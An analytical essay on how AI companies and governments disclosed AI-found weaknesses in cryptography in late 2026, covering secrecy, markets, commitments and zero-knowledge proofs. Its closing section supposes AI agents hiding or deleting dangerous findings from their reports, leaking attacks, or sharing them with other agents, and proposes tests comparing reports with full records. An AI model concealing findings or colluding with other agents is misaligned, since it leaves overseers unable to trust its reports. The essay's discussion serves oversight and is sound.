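Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November concerned the mathematics behind the new cryptographic standards meant to resist quantum computers. Before publishing, Anthropic showed the results to the US government and an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The panel found that the main attack did not break the standards, though it expected the attack to improve. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. Goldwasser (2026) estimates that threatening today's systems would take quantum computing resources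 "of astronomical proportions" (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

Full publication was the right choice here. Attackers gained almost nothing they could use, and other mathematicians could check the results and look for improvements before anyone built a suitable machine. The outside assessment also meant readers didn't have to rely on Anthropic's description of its own discovery.

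The main harm was alarm. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, thought that a "completely theoretical" result had received more attention than it deserved. Such publicity might lead an organisation to believe the new standards are broken and postpone adopting them, leaving it on older methods that are more vulnerable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

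### The warning of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers, three US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". In a joint statement published by the NSA, the agencies did not name the companies or the methods, and they assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards.

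Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid, and unrelated to the lattice papers. In Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, he says the agency learned of it through classified channels, declines to identify the methods, and refers questions about who found it to the NSA.

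The companies identified themselves two days later. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported these to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They did not name the affected methods.

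### How secrecy buys time

The best argument for withholding the methods is that replacement takes years and an attacker can record messages in the meantime. The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple test for whether a switch will come too late. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the old cryptography, and z the number of years until an attacker can break it. Some messages will be exposed if

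x + y > z

Suppose messages must stay secret for two years, replacement takes three years, and attackers need four years to discover the method themselves. Anything sent in the last year before the switch will be exposed, because it must stay secret beyond year 4. If tighter secrecy delays the attackers until year 5, they can't read any message while it still matters. If publication lets them start in year 1, they can read everything sent during the three years while it still matters.

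The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A published repair can't protect messages that someone has already copied, so publishing a weakness in encryption mostly helps attackers at first.

Whitehouse added that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. If only a few governments could, the case for secrecy may be a little weaker for an ordinary bank customer, but it is stronger for a diplomat or a dissident.

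### Markets and users left to guess

Outsiders began working out the missing details almost at once. The NSA's guidance listed several widely used methods for operators to find and remove. Valsorda compared that list with the agency's earlier recommendations and concluded the same day that one popular group of methods was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Because the news came from AI companies and the agencies mentioned no advance in quantum computing, he also inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers.

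Others were less sure what the list meant. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one method from each family, so a method's absence from its list doesn't show that it is insecure. He records that people had read the NSA's text as "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" or "It depends". Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that more methods were affected than Valsorda had inferred. Prince had been briefed but said he could not yet give all the details.

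The official messages are technically consistent, because a threat that is years away can still require work to start today if the work will take years. But a reader could easily conclude that one agency is wrong after seeing the NSA say "immediately accelerate" while the NCSC said "no immediate threat" and kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The NCSC also called for "urgent action" on those unchanged timelines. The agencies could have avoided much of the confusion by explaining in one sentence that the attack was not imminent but the repair was slow.

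Guesses also had financial effects. Constantin's *Prince* (2026) carried a headline linking the warning with a two-year low in the price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove ownership. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) includes a report that, within hours, the owners of four wallets untouched since bitcoin's first year moved 50 bitcoin from each to more secure addresses. Prices fall for many reasons, and the owners may just have read the news. Still, a few people knew which methods were affected while everyone else was trading on rumours. Anyone briefed on such a discovery should be barred from trading on it, and the companies should say so publicly.

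Cook (2026) reported in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that, by 5 December, two weeks of vague rumours had become specific. If the rumours are right, keeping the affected methods secret no longer protects much, though attackers would still learn from official confirmation that the search is worth paying for. If they are wrong, secrecy is protecting something, but engineers may be spending their first and most valuable months replacing the wrong things.

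Withholding the attack seems clearly justified, but it is much harder to justify keeping the names of the affected methods secret, because defenders need them to decide what to replace first. Keeping the names secret might have been reasonable for a few weeks while the largest providers prepared, but the agencies and companies have set no public date for reviewing that decision.

### Two companies and one government

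Any competent mathematician could check the claims in the lattice papers. But for the weaknesses in current cryptography, people outside a small group have to trust Anthropic, OpenAI, the US government and the people they have chosen to brief.

All of them have interests of their own. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, and it once kept a Windows flaw secret for its own use until its hacking tool leaked. Wang (2026) suspects in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the agency already knew about the new weakness and decided to warn people only once AI models could find it. His evidence is mostly that an NSA list from 2015 left out the methods now under suspicion, an omission that has other possible explanations. But the agency can't easily disprove the theory without releasing the information it wants to protect.

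The two companies know what to fix first. Instead of taking several more years, they plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Eight large technology companies, including these two, publicly urged everyone to switch as soon as possible. Hospitals and small software firms received that advice without the details that would help them choose where to begin.

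An outside panel could reduce this dependence on trust. The group that assessed the lattice papers, or one like it with security clearances, could examine the withheld findings and state publicly how serious they are, whether the companies reported them promptly, and whether the government's advice is adequate. The companies say they reported promptly, but nobody can check that without the discovery dates. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery is valid, which helps, but the NCSC is a close partner of the NSA and answered none of these questions.

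### Goldwasser's argument against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks AI companies should keep looking for such weaknesses. She supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time, but distinguishes it from slowing down discovery. She argues that mathematics can't be contained within one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would make defenders less likely to find a weakness first without stopping adversaries from making similar discoveries.

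Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as her article discloses. Her argument doesn't depend on this, though, and the history of cryptography supports her. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed.

The recent events also support her. If two companies separately found weaknesses within months, a third laboratory could probably do so too. The evidence would be stronger if both companies had found the same weaknesses, but they did not say whether they had.

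Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in their joint statement to defend their testing. But her argument also implies that secrecy is useful only for a limited time. If adversaries can find the weakness themselves, withholding the method only delays them, and the delay is worthwhile only if defenders use the time.

OpenAI's conduct fits her argument less well. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in The Information that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had recently told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen reportedly worried that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". A short pause to tighten security would be sensible, because a stolen discovery could do great harm, but a long one would be the slowdown that Goldwasser warns against.

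Both companies also say they are increasing safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards may stop criminals, but they may also stop university cryptographers from checking the methods everyone uses. The companies should offer those researchers controlled access. Otherwise, the most capable testing will take place only inside the companies.

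### Proving a discovery without revealing it

A company that withholds an attack can still prove some things about it, most simply with a cryptographic commitment. The company runs its report through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string with a date. The same file always gives the same string, changing a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. When the company later releases the report, anyone can run it through the same function and confirm that the report existed on that date and has not changed.

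When Anthropic described the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, most of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The company therefore published hashes of its reports on some of them and promised to release the reports later. Outsiders will then be able to compare the reports with the hashes and confirm that the company didn't invent those discoveries afterwards.

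Publishing a file's hash as a commitment proves only that the file existed by then, and its contents may still be wrong. A company could also commit to several contradictory claims and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so it should number its commitments and eventually open all of them. If a report is short, the company also needs to add random text before computing the hash, because an outsider could otherwise guess likely wordings and check whether their hashes match the published one.

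A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would be right half the time by luck, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

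In March 2026, Google researchers published a lower estimate of the quantum computing resources needed to break the cryptography that protects bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. They kept the attack's detailed design secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which let readers check, without seeing the design, that the researchers had one of the size they claimed. Readers still had to judge the researchers' assumptions about future hardware for themselves.

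Anthropic and OpenAI could have used either tool in December. A cryptographic commitment to their reports and discovery dates would have revealed nothing, and would let people check the companies' account later. A public zero-knowledge proof would have been more awkward, because a company must say which method it can break. The company could give the proof privately to an outside panel, but the panel would learn only that the attack works. The panel would need more details to judge how soon someone else might find it.

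### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone having time to write the fix. Many software maintainers are volunteers who have to understand each report, change the code without breaking something else, and persuade users to install the new version. An AI model can write reports as fast as these volunteers can read them.

A fixed deadline becomes dangerous when a project receives more reports than it can handle in time. Suppose a small project receives valid reports of 40 flaws at once and can fix five a month, so it needs eight months to fix them all. After a three-month deadline, it will have fixed 15, and a finder who publishes everything on schedule will give attackers the details of the other 25. If the finder waits for all the repairs, other people who find the same flaws will have longer to use them.

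The company running the tests can help a good deal by sending the most serious reports first, checking each one before sending it, and including a tested repair. It can also pay maintainers for the extra work, since a company with the money to find thousands of flaws can usually help fix many of them. The repairs a test makes necessary should count as part of its burden, just as the days that kernel developers spent checking old code were part of the burden of the Linux patch experiment.

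Testers could also search for flaws more slowly. That conflicts with Goldwasser's advice only if the undiscovered flaws would otherwise have been repaired. Another report does little to help a defender who already has 35 waiting, unless the new flaw is worse than the others. A flaw in widely used cryptography affects so many people that knowing about it early is valuable even when replacing the cryptography will take years.

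Some people are also less able than others to fix a weakness. Whitehouse said that the new standards already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people with reputable services and automatic updates would get the protection without doing anything. The remaining systems are likely to include old and specialised equipment without such updates, so a high overall figure can be reassuring even while the people least able to replace their equipment remain exposed.

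### When an AI agent makes the discovery

An AI agent that works alone for hours may find a weakness before any person has seen it. The agent can report the finding to the people who set the task, leave it out of its summary, or delete the files that contain it. The human disclosure process starts only if the agent reports the weakness.

If an agent leaves a dangerous finding out of its report, the flaw remains and the people responsible for repairing it don't know about it. A model trained not to help with attacks might omit the finding out of caution, and the new safeguards around cryptography may make this more likely. Deleting the finding is worse, because even a suspicious investigator might be unable to recover the evidence. In both cases the agent would be deciding for everyone who depends on the flawed system, without the knowledge or authority to do so.

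Reporting can go wrong too. An agent might put a working attack in a log that hundreds of employees can read, or email it to an outsider it believes is responsible for the software. It might also share the finding with other agents. In the Hugging Face incident, supposedly separate agents shared information with one another.

Developers should give agents a restricted place to put dangerous findings and name a person to read them. The ordinary summary should say that a finding exists and where the details are, so that readers don't mistake the missing details for a clean result. The system should keep copies of the agent's work that the agent can't alter, in case it deletes something.

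Testers can check the agent's behaviour safely by planting an invented weakness in an isolated project and asking for an ordinary progress report. They should compare the report with the complete record of what the agent did, because the report alone won't show whether the agent missed the weakness or found it and kept quiet. Half of the runs could include explicit instructions on where to report dangerous findings. If agents report much more often with these instructions, the developer can easily improve reporting by adding them. If agents still omit the finding, the developer has a reason not to leave them unsupervised on real systems.

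Running several copies of one model on the same task gives less protection than it may seem to, because the copies have the same training and may all fail to report a weakness for the same reason. A model from a different developer would be a better check, but that developer would also learn about the weakness.
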